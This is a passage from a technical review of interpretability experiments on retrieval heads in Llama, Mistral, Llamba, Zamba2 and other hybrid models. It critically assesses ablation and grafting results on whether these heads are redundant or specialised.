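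The mistakes also suggest damage beyond retrieval. One GSM8K problem is to find the total cost of three pairs each of shorts, pants and shoes, at $16.50, $22.50 and $42 a pair. With 100 retrieval heads masked, Mistral-7B-Instruct used $22 for the pants and left out the shoes, which looks like a failure to retrieve the prices. But it also calculated three times $16.50 as $59.10 instead of $49.50, even though it had copied that price correctly.

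Wu and colleagues conclude that retrieval heads matter much less when the model answers without reasoning, because it then relies mainly on knowledge stored in its weights. The GSM8K result cannot support this, since the intact model scored only 2.5 without reasoning and masking could hardly lower that. MMLU provides better evidence. Without reasoning, the model scored 57.0 intact and 54.0 with 100 retrieval heads masked, about the same as with 100 random heads masked. With reasoning, masking 50 retrieval heads lowered the score to 26.1, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so masking more heads could hardly lower it further. On MuSiQue, the scores with reasoning were low throughout, and without reasoning, masking random heads lowered the score more than masking retrieval heads.

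Shan and colleagues provide newer evidence that written-out reasoning depends on retrieval heads. They had Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B reason through two additional tasks, which they had also posed without reasoning, and disabled the heads that fetched the next record. On inputs not used to choose the heads, this impaired the models' ability to name the next record more than disabling equally many random heads from the same layers did. Because they measured one retrieval step and not only the final answer, the result is more informative about retrieval than the GSM8K scores are. But they had only 79 to 94 test cases for each combination of model and task.

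### Do the heads overlap or divide the needle?

In the ICLR version, Wu and colleagues wrote that retrieval heads complement one another, which could mean either that they act as backups or that they divide the labour. Their wording in the preprint, that the heads "compensate each other's functionality", is closer to describing backups. But in both versions they also described each head as holding a small piece of the needle, which suggests a division of labour.

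The released scores rule out a strict division of the needle among the heads. Each score is the share of the needle's tokens that a head copies, so the sum of several heads' scores is the average number of those heads that copy each token. If ten heads each copied a different tenth of the needle, each would score 0.1 and the sum would be 1. The scores of the ten strongest heads in Llama-2-7B-80K sum to 6.17, so on average about six of them copy each token. The top two copy 94% and 92% of the tokens, so they must overlap on at least 86%.

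Wu and colleagues also measured how often each head copies at least one token of the needle. The 12 strongest retrieval heads in Llama-2-7B-80K did so in every context, as did the 36 strongest in Yi-6B-200K, while weaker heads were active only for certain tokens and contexts. For example, some heads copied the whole San Francisco sentence, and others copied only "eating a sandwich" or "in Dolores Park". A head that copies only one token each time would still count as always active, but most of the 12 copied much more.

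If those 12 heads are also the first 12 in the ranking, as the description "strongest" suggests, masking 20 heads removed all of them and eight more. The model still scored 63.6, so it could often find the needle without any of its always-active heads. The context-dependent heads must therefore be able to replace them partly, but not fully, since the score was 31.1 points lower than with random heads masked.

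The division of labour fits these weaker heads better. After 20 removals, about 13 heads above the threshold remain, with scores between 0.1 and 0.4. On average, between one and five of them copy each token of the needle, which might be enough if they are spread evenly over it. But if several copy "in Dolores Park" and none copies "eat a sandwich", the model will omit the second phrase. This would explain why incomplete answers appear before invented ones. A more direct test would be to mask only the heads that copy a particular phrase and check whether the model loses only that phrase.

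Together, the scores and errors suggest that the strong heads largely overlap, while the weak ones cover different fragments. This overlap does not prove that one head can replace another, because the outputs of six heads that copy the same token may simply add together, like those of the additive heads in the toy circuits.

Newer models show a similar mixture. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* counted the heads that copied each token of a random identifier hidden in the text. In Llama-3.1-8B, an average of 13 heads copied each token, and 238 of the 1,024 heads copied at least one. In Llama-2-13B, the closest relative of Wu and colleagues' main model, the average was about 6, and 172 of the 1,600 heads copied at least one. The active heads also changed quickly. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average similarity between the sets of heads active for consecutive tokens was equivalent to two sets of 13 sharing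 only about six heads.

The study also masked growing numbers of the heads active at each step in Llama-3.1-8B. Once five or more were masked, an average of 4.5 to 7 heads from the model's fixed top 20 started copying tokens that they had not copied before. These figures are peaks for any one step of an answer, so the typical number was lower. Accuracy still fell from 100% to zero by the time 20 heads were masked. The study presents this as further evidence that the active heads are irreplaceable, and the new heads clearly did not make up for losing all the active ones. But with 13 heads active on average, masking 20 removes every active head at most steps, so accuracy could fall to zero even if any one of the 13 had been enough to copy the answer. Exact-match scoring of the identifier also makes the fall steeper.

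## The steep loss when one head is removed from Llama

In Wu and colleagues' experiment, a model lost half of its retrieval ability only after they had masked about 50 heads. Bick and colleagues report a much steeper loss from disabling a single attention head in Llama-3.1-8B. Their abstract states that they used a pruned copy of the model, and they had already removed about half of its 1,024 heads. Accuracy fell from 66% to 25% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing earns 25%. In the full model, such a drop would look like strong evidence for a specialised circuit with no backup, but what this result shows about redundancy depends largely on the pruning.

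### How two heads pick an answer letter

One MMLU question is about the central node of 802.11 wireless operations, and its options are A. WPA, B. Access Point, C. WAP and D. Access Port. The model has to reply with a letter, so it must both recall that the central node is an access point and find the letter next to those words in the prompt.

Bick and colleagues trace the search for the letter to two heads. L16H22 (head 22 in layer 16, both counted from zero) is the gather head. At the newline token that ends each answer line, it attends to the earlier tokens of the same line. At the end of the second line, for example, it reads "B", the full stop and "Access Point", and writes a summary of them into the residual stream. After layer 16, each of the four newline tokens holds a summary of its line.

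L17H24, in the next layer, is the aggregate head. It attends mainly to the four newlines from the last position, where the prompt ends with "Answer:". The second newline gets much more weight than the others, so the head mostly copies the summary there, including the letter B, and the model answers B. This can work only if earlier layers have already related the options to the question, because otherwise nothing would mark the second summary as the right one. The selection is also imperfect, since both heads sometimes attend to irrelevant tokens.

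Lieberum and colleagues had earlier found a similar pair in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, and called the later head a "correct letter" head. Bick, Xing and Gu preferred a broader name because they saw such heads retrieve information in other tasks too. The aggregate head would get a retrieval score of zero on this question under Wu and colleagues' measure, because the head's attention peaks on a newline while the model outputs "B".

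### Reducing the model to one pair

Bick and colleagues first deleted layers from the end of the network and tested what was left. Scores on six tests of general knowledge and common sense declined gradually. The MMLU score held steady until they deleted layer 17, then dropped sharply, which suggested that a single layer was essential. They then took the smallest model that still did well, which ends with layer 17, and removed its layers one at a time, restoring each before removing the next. Layer 16 proved essential as well. The first experiment could not have revealed that, because deleting from the end removes layer 17 before layer 16.

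Next, they zeroed the heads in these two layers one at a time and found a few whose removal drastically lowered MMLU accuracy. Finally, they zeroed every head in the two layers except L16H22 and L17H24, and tested the model with both of these active, with each one alone, and with neither. All heads in layers 0 to 15 stayed active throughout.

| Heads left in layers 16 and 17 | MMLU | Knowledge tests |
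|---|---|---|
| Gather head (L16H22) and aggregate head (L17H24) | 66.32% | 39.09% |
| Aggregate head only | 24.36% | 39.18% |
| Gather head only | 25.59% | 39.21% |
| Neither | 25.56% | 39.21% |

In the first row of the table, the model is already missing 510 heads: all 448 in its last 14 layers and 62 of the 64 in layers 16 and 17. The intact model scores 68.1% on MMLU, so removing about half of its heads lowered its score by less than two points. Removing one more head then dropped the score to chance.

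The knowledge scores hardly differ between rows, and Bick, Xing and Gu take this as a sign that the two heads serve retrieval specifically. The table is weak evidence for this, because the scores had little room to fall. The intact model averages 68.5% on the knowledge tests and the reduced model about 39%, while guessing would score about 33%, since two of the six tests offer two options per question and the others usually offer four.

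Bick, Xing and Gu also infer from the low knowledge scores that MMLU mainly tests retrieval and requires little knowledge. But choosing "Access Point" over "WPA" requires some knowledge of wireless networks. The knowledge tests compare the probabilities the model assigns to the full wording of each answer, whereas MMLU compares only the probabilities of the answer letters. Without its last 14 layers, the model may still contain the knowledge but be unable to score whole phrases correctly.

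### The pair test at the floor

In the table, removing the gather head lowers accuracy by 0.42, removing the aggregate head lowers it by 0.41, and removing both lowers it by 0.41. The pair test gives $I = 0.41 - 0.42 - 0.41 = -0.42$. Each removal eliminates all the accuracy above chance, so if we measure the drops as fractions of that accuracy, $I$ is about −1, the value for two heads in series.

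As with the induction heads in Pythia-2.8B, the negative $I$ is less informative than it looks. Removing either head lowers performance by about 41 points, all the way to chance, so $I$ had to be negative. Two heads working in parallel would produce the same four rows if neither supplied enough evidence on its own.

The heads' attention patterns and a masking test give better evidence that they work in series. Bick and colleagues allowed the gather head to attend only within each answer line, and the aggregate head to attend only to the tokens that end those lines. With these restrictions, the reduced model did as well on MMLU as the unmodified model. The aggregate head can therefore find the right letter from the summaries at those tokens, without attending to the letters themselves. The masks didn't apply to the first 16 layers, so heads there may have supplied some of the information in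 the summaries.

### Needed in the reduced network, perhaps not in the full one

The table shows that in the reduced network, one pair of heads in layers 16 and 17 is enough for nearly full MMLU accuracy, and the network fails if either head is removed. The intact model may still have a backup, because the pruning would have removed any backup in layer 16 or later before the test began.

In the circuit of five interchangeable heads, for instance, the last head would seem irreplaceable to an experimenter who had already removed the other four. In the order that Bick, Xing and Gu used, the collapse comes at the 511th removal. This shows that the model can do without the first 510 heads together, but not how much it would lose if the 511th were removed first.

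One candidate for the missing backup is L17H27, which they describe as another strong aggregate head in the same layer as L17H24, but it was inactive in all four rows of the table. There may be others in later layers. Cutting the network after layer 17 also favours a pair that finishes its work early, because the final matrix then reads the residual stream at that point, and a second route to the answer that finished in layer 20 could not contribute. In the uncut network, later heads might even contribute more after L17H24 is removed, which would be self-repair.

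Some possible backups did remain. The 512 heads in layers 0 to 15 were active in every row, but they did not make up for the loss of the gather head. The other heads in layers 16 and 17, including L17H27, were also active when Bick, Xing and Gu zeroed single heads to find the critical ones. The losses were still drastic, so these neighbours were at most partial substitutes in the shortened network.

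### Key-value lookup in the intact model

Bick and colleagues also removed the two heads from the intact Llama-3.1-8B and tested it on a lookup task. The prompt lists words with numbers, such as "scallops:84", followed by a request for one word's number. They appended each number in the list to the prompt and took the one with the highest probability under the model as its answer. They used 55 dictionary sizes, with 1,000 prompts each.

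With 20 pairs in the dictionary, the intact model was right 85.6% of the time. Accuracy fell to 76% without the gather head and to 62% without the aggregate head. Guessing would be right about 5% of the time if the 20 numbers are all different. The model therefore kept about 88% of its above-chance accuracy without the gather head and 71% without the aggregate head, whereas the reduced network kept none on MMLU.

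These losses are substantial for the removal of a single head, but the intact model clearly has other ways to find the number. The other heads involved may be backups that take over only when that head is removed, or they may contribute all along.

If the aggregate head could get its summaries only from L16H22, removing L16H22 would disable both heads and lower accuracy by at least 23.6 points, the loss from removing the aggregate head alone. Removing L16H22 lowered accuracy by only 9.6 points, so it is partly replaceable. On many prompts, the aggregate head must get what it needs another way, perhaps from another gather head or directly from the number's own token. Bick, Xing and Gu did not remove both heads together, which would have shown how far the two depend on each other. Accuracy would stay near 62% if the gather head's contribution passes entirely through the aggregate head, and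 would fall to about 52% if their contributions are separate and add up.

The intact and reduced models were tested on different tasks, so pruning may not explain the whole contrast. In the lookup task, the word in the question also appears in the dictionary, right before its number. Heads that match repeated words, such as induction heads, could use this to find the number without any summary. In the wireless question, no repeated word leads to the letter B. Removing L17H24 from the intact model might therefore do more damage on MMLU than on lookup.

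When Bick, Xing and Gu disabled ten retrieval heads at once in the intact model, MMLU accuracy fell only to 61.9%, but the ten may not have included the pair L17H24 and L16H22. They ranked heads by the model's accuracy at 20-pair lookup after each was removed. A head whose removal lowers lookup accuracy to 62% would come sixth in their published list of 50 heads for Llama-3.1-8B, yet neither head in the pair appears there. The list may belong to another model. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 heads per layer, but no head in the list has a number above 23, which would fit the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, with 24. For 30 of the 50 heads, the listed accuracy after removal is also higher than the intact model's 85.6%. Any mistake may affect only the published table and not the experiment.

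### Larger dictionaries and a trailing space

Removing the aggregate head reduced accuracy more as the dictionary grew, and Bick and colleagues conclude that this head matters more on harder tasks. It may do more when it has more summaries to select from. But accuracy would also fall more if the head's contribution stayed constant while the extra pairs shrank the right number's lead over the other numbers, so accuracy alone can't distinguish these explanations.

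The measured effect of removing a single head also depends on whether the prompt ends with a space. Bick, Xing and Gu tested a question ending in "is" with and without a space after it. Without the space, they saw clear effects of single heads with as few as 20 to 30 pairs. With the space, which makes the continuation more natural, they needed much longer dictionaries to see similar effects. They suggest that the model then spreads retrieval over more heads. The space might also make the task easier, so that the model can still answer after losing any one head. Their protocol for testing heads omits the space because the effects are clearer without it. The losses of 9.6 and 23.6 points may therefore overstate how much the model depends on the two heads when the prompt is more natural.

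### Grafting Llama's heads into another model

Adding heads to a model that lacks them avoids the problem of the experimenter having already removed the backups. Bick and colleagues did this with a version of Llamba-8B, a state-space model with the same number of layers as Llama-3.1-8B. They trained each layer separately to reproduce the output of the corresponding Llama layer, then assembled the layers without training them together. The assembled model scored 64% on the knowledge tests, close to Llama's 69%, but only 33% on MMLU, compared with Llama's 67%.

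They then replaced one layer at a time with the original from Llama, without further training. Most replacements barely changed the MMLU score or lowered it. Replacing layer 17 raised it to 50%. To find out which heads were responsible, they grafted single heads:

| Taken from Llama | MMLU |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 33% |
| L17H24 | 44% |
| L17H24 and L17H27 | 50% |
| All of layer 17 | 50% |
| The whole model | 67% |

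One head closes about a third of the gap to Llama and two heads close half of it, while the other 30 heads in the layer add nothing measurable, which supports the claim that aggregation is sparse. The test adds a head to a working model, so damage from an ablation can't explain the gain.

The results also show that L17H24 is not Llama's only useful aggregate head, at least in this hybrid, because adding L17H27 raised the score by another six points. The scores above don't show how far the two heads overlap, because they don't include L17H27 alone. If L17H27 also added six points alone, the two contributions would add up. If it added more, say ten points, part of its effect would duplicate L17H24's, and it could partly replace that head.

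L17H24, the aggregate head, also improved MMLU without L16H22, Llama's own gather head. The state-space layers that imitate layers 0 to 16 must have provided summaries it could use, so the aggregate head needs usable input but not necessarily from L16H22. Because those layers were trained to reproduce Llama's outputs, their success doesn't show whether another head in Llama would fill the role after an ablation.

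### How strong the case for specialisation is

The pruned model and the grafting experiment both provide good evidence for sparsity. Even in the intact model, removing L17H24 hurt lookup far more than we would expect if the 1,024 heads were interchangeable. Bick and colleagues are also right that retrieval heads shouldn't each be treated as independently responsible, since a head that reads summaries depends on whatever produced them.

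Gather and aggregate heads are not always in adjacent layers, and information may pass through intermediate steps between them. The paper acknowledges that pruning is then less effective at finding the pair, and suggests activation patching instead, in which an experimenter copies internal values from one run of the model into another. It also restricts the reduced-model method to MMLU. On most other tests, cutting layers damages knowledge the model needs, so scores fall for reasons unrelated to retrieval. For those tests, the paper uses the full model and disables only the retrieval heads.

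Their later work suggests that lookup involves a larger group of heads. In *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids*, Bick, Xing and Gu (2026) started from Llama-3.2-1B, which has 512 attention heads, and ranked the heads by how much lookup accuracy fell when they removed each one. They kept the highest-ranked heads, replaced the rest with state-space components and trained the new model to imitate the original. Lookup accuracy was 13.2% with no attention heads, 90.0% with five and 99.0% with ten, compared with 99.3% in the original. On five tests that depend heavily on retrieval, the model with ten heads averaged 95% of the original's score.

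The choice of heads mattered more than their number. Bick and colleagues also built a version that kept all 128 heads in layers 1, 5, 9 and 13, but it reached only 89% of the original's average on the same tests. The version with ten well-chosen heads did better, which is hard to explain if retrieval is spread evenly over all heads.

But this experiment, like the one on the pruned Llama, is hard to use as evidence about redundancy in the original model. In a version with 20 attention heads, removing any one of 11 particular heads lowered lookup accuracy from 99.3% to below 70%. Those 11 have no full substitute in the new model, but it had already lost the other 492 attention heads. Training also gave the new components a chance to compensate. The result therefore shows how few attention heads a retrained model can work with, but it doesn't show what the discarded heads could have done in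 the original. Bick, Xing and Gu tested only models with fewer than three billion parameters, and they note that redundancy among heads may differ in larger ones.

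## Transformers, state-space models and hybrids compared

Bick and colleagues base their rule about steep and gentle ablation curves largely on a comparison of architectures. When they removed up to 30 retrieval heads, Llama, a transformer, had steep drops in its scores on several tests, while the scores of Llamba-8B, a state-space model, hardly changed. They conclude that transformers rely on a few specialised heads and that state-space models spread retrieval over many weaker, overlapping ones. The models are well suited to this comparison because Llamba-8B was distilled from Llama-3.1-8B, that is, trained to imitate it.

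### Heads in a state-space model

Llamba's layers are of a type called Mamba-2. They also consist of heads, and an experimenter can zero a head's output just as in a transformer. Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026), in *The Key Handoff*, write what such a layer reads from its memory at position $t$ as

$$y_t = \sum_{s \le t} \Big(\prod_{r=s+1}^{t} a_r\Big)\,(C_t^\top B_s)\,x_s$$

Here $x_s$ is the value that token $s$ stored, $B_s$ is the key for that value, and $C_t$ is the current query. Like attention, the layer mostly retrieves values whose keys match the query. The factors $a_r$ set how much of each older value remains.

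Attention rescales its match scores so that one token can take nearly all the weight. Mamba-2 lacks this step and adds all tokens into one fixed-size memory, where similar entries can blur together. Bick and colleagues saw this blurring in Llamba's aggregate heads, which attend to the token that ends each text segment but also to its neighbours. A model made of such imprecise heads might well need several of them to do the work of one attention head.

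Memory size may not be the only problem. *Beyond State Capacity* (2026) tested Mamba, an earlier state-space model, with the question placed before the text to indicate what to retrieve. The paper reports that Mamba could still fail to retrieve selectively when memory size was not the limit.

### Thirty removals in Llama and Llamba

Bick and colleagues removed heads from the intact models ten at a time, starting with those whose removal on its own had most hurt performance on the 20-pair lookup task. They tested the models on MMLU, SWDE (which asks for facts stated in the text of a web page), BBH (hard reasoning problems) and the six knowledge tests.

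| Model | Heads removed | MMLU | SWDE | BBH | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 | 68.1 | 90.8 | 45.1 | 68.5 |
| | 10 | 61.9 | 87.3 | 37.7 | 67.1 |
| | 20 | 38.1 | 79.5 | 29.2 | 64.8 |
| | 30 | 38.7 | 74.0 | 29.0 | 64.4 |
| Llamba-8B | 0 | 60.7 | 20.0 | 11.0 | 69.1 |
| | 10 | 59.6 | 18.3 | 11.6 | 68.8 |
| | 20 | 59.0 | 18.6 | 11.4 | 68.6 |
| | 30 | 58.1 | 18.1 | 11.4 | 68.2 |
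| Llamba-3B | 0 | 52.5 | 21.3 | 9.2 | 63.8 |
| | 10 | 42.6 | 18.6 | 9.0 | 63.7 |
| | 20 | 41.3 | 18.1 | 9.0 | 63.1 |
| | 30 | 41.2 | 18.1 | 9.0 | 62.6 |

On MMLU, removals hurt the 8B Llama much more than Llamba-8B. Intact Llama scores 43.1 points above chance. It keeps 86% of that margin after ten removals, 30% after twenty and 32% after thirty. Llamba-8B still has 93% of its margin after thirty.

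However, the rule leads to different conclusions about Llama depending on the task. On SWDE, the same removals leave 96%, 88% and 81% of the original score. If a steep curve means specialised heads and a gentle one means overlapping heads, Llama's heads are specialised on MMLU and overlapping on SWDE. Redundancy can depend on the task. A model may have a second way to copy a phrase from a web page but none to match an answer with its letter. That would be a difference between tasks and would not show that transformers in general lack backups.

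The difference between the tests may not reflect redundancy. In the circuit of ten additive heads, accuracy either collapsed or fell in a straight line, depending only on how much evidence the prompts required. MMLU questions may need more of what these heads provide. The gap between the tests is also narrower in Llama-3.2-3B, which keeps 20% of its MMLU margin and 67% of its SWDE score after twenty removals.

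Llama-8B's MMLU score also falls in an unexpected pattern. Removing the ten top-ranked heads, which should matter most, lowers it by 6.2 points, while removing the next ten lowers it by another 23.8. The second ten may have compensated for the loss of the first, which would be redundancy inside the supposedly specialised model. Or the lookup ranking may be a poor guide to which heads matter for MMLU, and the published ranking for Llama-3.1-8B may not belong to that model. Scores on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, fall in a similar pattern, from 27.3 to 21.7, 9.4 and 7.8.

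The table has no control in which random heads are removed. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) does include such a control for state-space and hybrid models, comparing the effect of removing heads that carry task information with that of removing random heads. Bick and colleagues instead rely on the knowledge scores, which fall by only 4.1 points in Llama-8B after thirty removals, so broad damage probably doesn't explain the collapse on MMLU.

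### Why Llamba's curve is nearly flat

Bick and colleagues write that Llamba-8B keeps over 95% of its performance on retrieval and knowledge tests after thirty removals. This is true of its raw MMLU score, but on SWDE it keeps only about 90%.

Llamba-8B's SWDE and BBH scores are weak evidence either way because they start so low that they have little room to fall. It starts at 20.0 on SWDE's web-page questions, where Llama starts at 90.8, and at 11.0 on BBH. Bick and colleagues left out GSM8K for Llamba because its training included no mathematical datasets. MMLU is therefore the only test in the table that can support the claim of a slow decline.

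On MMLU, Llamba-3B behaves differently from the larger Llamba model. Removing the first ten heads lowers its score by 9.9 points, more than for Llama-8B (6.2) or Llama-3B (7.2), but removing the next twenty has almost no further effect. After ten removals it keeps 64% of its margin over chance, compared with 86% for Llama-8B. Stopping at ten heads would therefore have made this state-space model look more specialised than Llama-8B.

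The selection of heads may explain both Llamba curves. In Llamba-8B, removing the top-ranked head alone lowers lookup accuracy to 38.2%, and removing the second alone lowers it to 44.6%. Accuracy varies little further down the list, from between 49.0% and 50.6% for the heads ranked 11th to 30th to 51.1% for the 50th. With 1,000 prompts, the sampling error of an accuracy near 50% is about 1.6 points, so the order in this part of the list could be largely chance, unless every head was tested on the same prompts. Most of the thirty removed heads therefore had little effect on lookup when removed alone.

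Removing a single head may have no effect because the head is idle or because another head can substitute for it, and a ranking based on single removals gives both kinds of head similar ranks. Removing heads in that order can leave a whole group of interchangeable retrieval heads in place, so the performance curve stays flat. The model would be redundant in that case, but the curve would also stay flat if the ranking had missed the relevant heads for any other reason.

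Ablating whole layers has the same problem. *Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs* (2026) disables one attention layer at a time to find the layers that matter for retrieval. It interprets a score near zero as redundancy, but a layer that does nothing for retrieval would get the same score.

There is direct evidence that the ranking missed heads that matter for MMLU in Llamba-8B. Bick and colleagues reduced this model to its first layers, as they did with Llama, and identified one gather head (L16H10) and two aggregate heads (L17H3 and L17H9). None of the three is among the model's 50 top-ranked heads. If the removals followed that list, they left all three in place, so the steady MMLU score is unsurprising.

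### The reduced state-space models

When Bick and colleagues removed those three heads, MMLU scores fell quickly. The set-up was the same as for the reduced Llama. Falcon-Mamba-7B, which uses an older kind of state-space layer, has thousands of small channels instead of a few dozen heads per layer, so the experimenters kept four channels for each role.

| Left in the last two layers | Llama-3.1-8B | Llamba-8B | Falcon-Mamba-7B |
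|---|---|---|---|
| Gather and aggregate | 66.3% | 58.9% | 52.3% |
| Aggregate only | 24.4% | 42.2% | 35.9% |
| Gather only | 25.6% | 38.0% | 39.4% |
| Neither | 25.6% | 29.8% | 25.0% |

Removing three heads from the reduced Llamba lowers performance by 29 points, while removing thirty from the intact model lowers it by 2.6. State-space heads therefore do not always produce the slow decline seen in the intact model. Bick and colleagues stress that retrieval is concentrated in a few heads in both architectures, which is in tension with their claim that Llamba spreads it widely.

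Still, these numbers support their claim of overlap better than the thirty removals do. Their description of the score after removing either role as near chance is accurate only for Llama. Llamba keeps 51% of its margin over chance without the gather head and 38% without the aggregate heads, while Falcon-Mamba keeps 40% and 53%. The pair test gives an interaction of −0.09 for Llamba and −0.02 for Falcon-Mamba, compared with −0.42 for Llama, so the roles in these two models are closer to additive than to a strict series. Some other part of these networks can apparently compensate in part, perhaps heads in the earlier layers, which all remained active.

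Bick and colleagues also argue that state-space models need more aggregate heads. By their count, the reduced Llama reaches 98% of its full MMLU score with one, Llamba reaches 95% with two, and Falcon-Mamba reaches 86% with four channels. This shows that each head does less and that retrieval is somewhat less sparse. But needing more heads doesn't mean that a model has more spare ones. Testing whether Llamba's two aggregate heads overlap would require removing each separately, and the table only reports results for removing them together.

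### One hybrid, three curves

Zamba2-7B is a hybrid of Mamba-2 layers and two attention layers whose weights it reuses at several depths. Bick and colleagues removed only attention heads from it, again in the order of the lookup ranking.

| Heads removed | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 65.1 | 63.0 | 57.3 | 54.0 | 50.6 | 37.7 | 36.2 |
| SWDE | 91.7 | 80.0 | 75.1 | 43.7 | 41.2 | 39.6 | 39.6 |
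| GSM8K | 60.5 | 40.1 | 27.6 | 18.4 | 14.9 | 7.5 | 7.2 |

The two retrieval tests decline in opposite orders in Llama and Zamba2-7B. In Llama, MMLU collapses while SWDE holds up. In Zamba2-7B, SWDE drops by 31 points between 20 and 30 removals, when MMLU still has 72% of its margin over chance. MMLU drops most between 40 and 50 removals. GSM8K declines from the start and loses more than half its score within the first 20 removals. The smaller Zamba2-2.7B looks more like Llama: after 20 removals, MMLU has fallen from 55.7 to 37.2 and SWDE only from 89.5 to 74.4.

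Heads are harder to count in Zamba2 because the ranking lists each appearance of a reused head separately. In the 7B model, head 28 of one shared layer fills the first six places and head 21 the next six. Sixty removals may therefore involve far fewer than sixty distinct sets of weights, so the horizontal axis is hard to compare with Llama's.

In a separate test, Bick and colleagues picked nine attention heads in Zamba2-7B that were especially important for MMLU. They disabled these heads only at the last token, so the heads could still process the rest of the prompt. MMLU fell from 64.3% to 34.9%, slightly lower than after removing 60 heads from the lookup ranking, while the knowledge score stayed at about 70%. How steeply MMLU declines as heads are removed therefore depends on how the heads are chosen.

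### Keeping the most focused heads

Michalak and Abreu approached hybrids from the other end. They removed the least focused attention heads first and asked how few the model could manage with. They measured focus by the entropy of a head's attention weights,

$$H(A) = -\sum_t a_t \log_2 a_t$$

where $a_t$ is the weight on token $t$. A head that puts all its weight on one token has an entropy of 0 bits. Spreading the weight evenly over four tokens gives 2 bits, and over 1,024 tokens 10 bits. In each attention layer they kept the $k$ heads with the lowest entropy and zeroed the others, choosing again as the model ran. In the main version they did this only while the model wrote its answer, so every head was active while it read the prompt.

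The test was the San Francisco needle in prompts of up to 4,096 tokens, with 100 prompts per model.

| Model | Attention layers | Heads per layer | Accuracy as $k$ decreases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamba-Mini-1.6 | 4 | 32 | 100% down to $k = 27$, then a decline, then a sudden fall to zero |
| RecurrentGemma-9B | 12 | 16 | Declines from the start, reaches zero at $k = 2$ |
| RecurrentGemma-2B | 8 | 10 | Stable until it collapses at $k = 1$ |

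Jamba shows a plateau, a decline and a final collapse. RecurrentGemma-9B has no plateau, and RecurrentGemma-2B has no gradual decline. Michalak and Abreu are inconsistent about where Jamba collapses, giving $k = 6$ in one place and $k = 4$ in another, and they treat $k = 5$ as the smallest setting with near-perfect retrieval. At $k = 5$, Jamba keeps 20 of its 128 attention heads, which is the roughly 15% in their headline result.

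These curves show how many heads are enough. If 20 focused heads retrieve nearly as well as all 128, the other 108 are unnecessary as long as those 20 are present. Some of the 108 might still be able to take over if the 20 were removed. Testing this would require removing the focused heads first and keeping the diffuse ones, as Wu and colleagues did in their transformers. The final collapse doesn't answer this question either, because any model that retrieves by attention must eventually fail as more heads are removed.

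Low entropy is also an imperfect sign of retrieval. A head that always attends to the first token of the prompt has near-zero entropy and takes up one of the $k$ places without retrieving anything. If it displaces a slightly less focused retrieval head, the collapse comes too early.

A full match with the needle sentence earned five points, a version with corrected grammar four, and the separate phrases at most three. A model that answers "You could eat a sandwich and sit in Dolores Park on a sunny day" has retrieved all the information but scores only 60%. Changes in wording could therefore explain part of the gradual decline, but not the fall to zero.

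Zani, Michalak and Abreu ran an earlier version of the experiment on RecurrentGemma-2B with all-or-nothing scoring. They placed the tipping point at about two of the ten heads per layer. Michalak and Abreu found it at one, and attribute the difference to their new scoring and prompt. In both experiments a small minority of heads was enough, but the model's baseline is low. In another of their experiments, the intact model scored only 50.3% on the needle test. Its attention covers only the last 2,048 tokens, so in longer prompts the needle can fall outside that window.

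### No attention, no retrieval

With every attention head removed ($k = 0$), all three hybrids scored zero. Michalak and Abreu then repeated the text and the question in the prompt, a technique that helps pure state-space models retrieve, but this did not restore retrieval in the hybrids.

This is good evidence that the recurrent layers in these models cannot substitute for attention. In the main version, those layers had processed the whole prompt with attention working normally, so their memory already held anything attention could contribute. They still could not reproduce enough of the needle to earn even a partial score.

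Removing all the attention heads provides no evidence about redundancy among them, because it also removes every possible backup. The score would be zero whether every head were essential or any single one were enough. Michalak and Abreu describe their result as a challenge to assumptions about redundancy in hybrids, which is fair for redundancy between kinds of layer.

Newer hybrids provide only a limited check. In *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) removed either all attention or all recurrent processing from Qwen3.5-0.8B and Falcon-H1-0.5B. In Qwen, MMLU fell from 48.9% to 21.4% without the six attention layers and to 25.0% without the 18 recurrent ones. But removing equal numbers of random layers did just as much harm. The mean score over five tests was 0.210 without attention and 0.206 without six random layers,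 while guessing would score roughly 0.20. Because all these ablated models performed at about the level of guessing, their scores can't show what either kind of layer does.

Borobia and colleagues therefore also measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting the next token of ordinary text. In Qwen it rose from 7.6 to 625 without attention and to 268,337 without the recurrent layers. Removing six random layers raised it to 41,154 on average, 66 times the value without attention, a ratio they label "redundancy". But that average depends on one trial out of five, which happened to remove the first layer and reached 204,370. The other four averaged 350, so without that trial, removing random layers raised perplexity less than removing attention did.

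The perplexity figures suggest that the recurrent layers do much of the ordinary language modelling. But Borobia and colleagues used short prompts and no dedicated retrieval test, so their results neither support nor contradict the claim that retrieval depends on attention alone.

### Retrieval from recurrent memory

Kale and colleagues challenge that claim more directly by changing the memory of the recurrent layers instead of removing the layers. In one of their prompts, a ball belongs to Alice, Alice is in the garden and Bob is in the kitchen, and the model has to output the ball's location. At the last token, they replaced the memory of the recurrent layers that follow the final attention layer with memory from a similar prompt in which Alice and Bob had swapped places. As a baseline, they used memory from a prompt without the swap. No attention layer follows these recurrent layers, so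 if the answer shifts towards the kitchen, a recurrent layer must have looked up Alice's location itself.

The swap shifted the odds of "kitchen" over "garden" in four of seven hybrids. In Nemotron-H, it multiplied them by 2.7 on average and raised them in all 200 stories. In the other three, the factors were smaller, down to about 1.3. RecurrentGemma-9B showed no such effect, which agrees with Michalak and Abreu's result for that model. Kale and colleagues had not expected a key-based lookup there, because its recurrent layers update a simple vector and do not store values under keys. The other two hybrids without the effect do have Mamba-2 memories. One of them is the parent from which NVIDIA pruned and distilled a model that shows the effect, so the type of layer alone doesn't determine whether a hybrid shows it.

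In normal operation, the swap changed the odds but not the model's first choice, because attention had already put "garden" well ahead. Kale and colleagues therefore repeated the test without the last attention layer's contribution at the final token. The swapped memory then raised the share of stories in which "kitchen" was the first choice by 22 percentage points in Nemotron-H, 11 points in Granite-4.0-H-Small, and 4.4 and 1.4 points in the other two models. The recurrent layers seem to provide a weak backup that becomes visible when attention no longer dominates the answer, although earlier attention layers were still working in this test. At least in Nemotron-H, the backup worked for places but not for room numbers.

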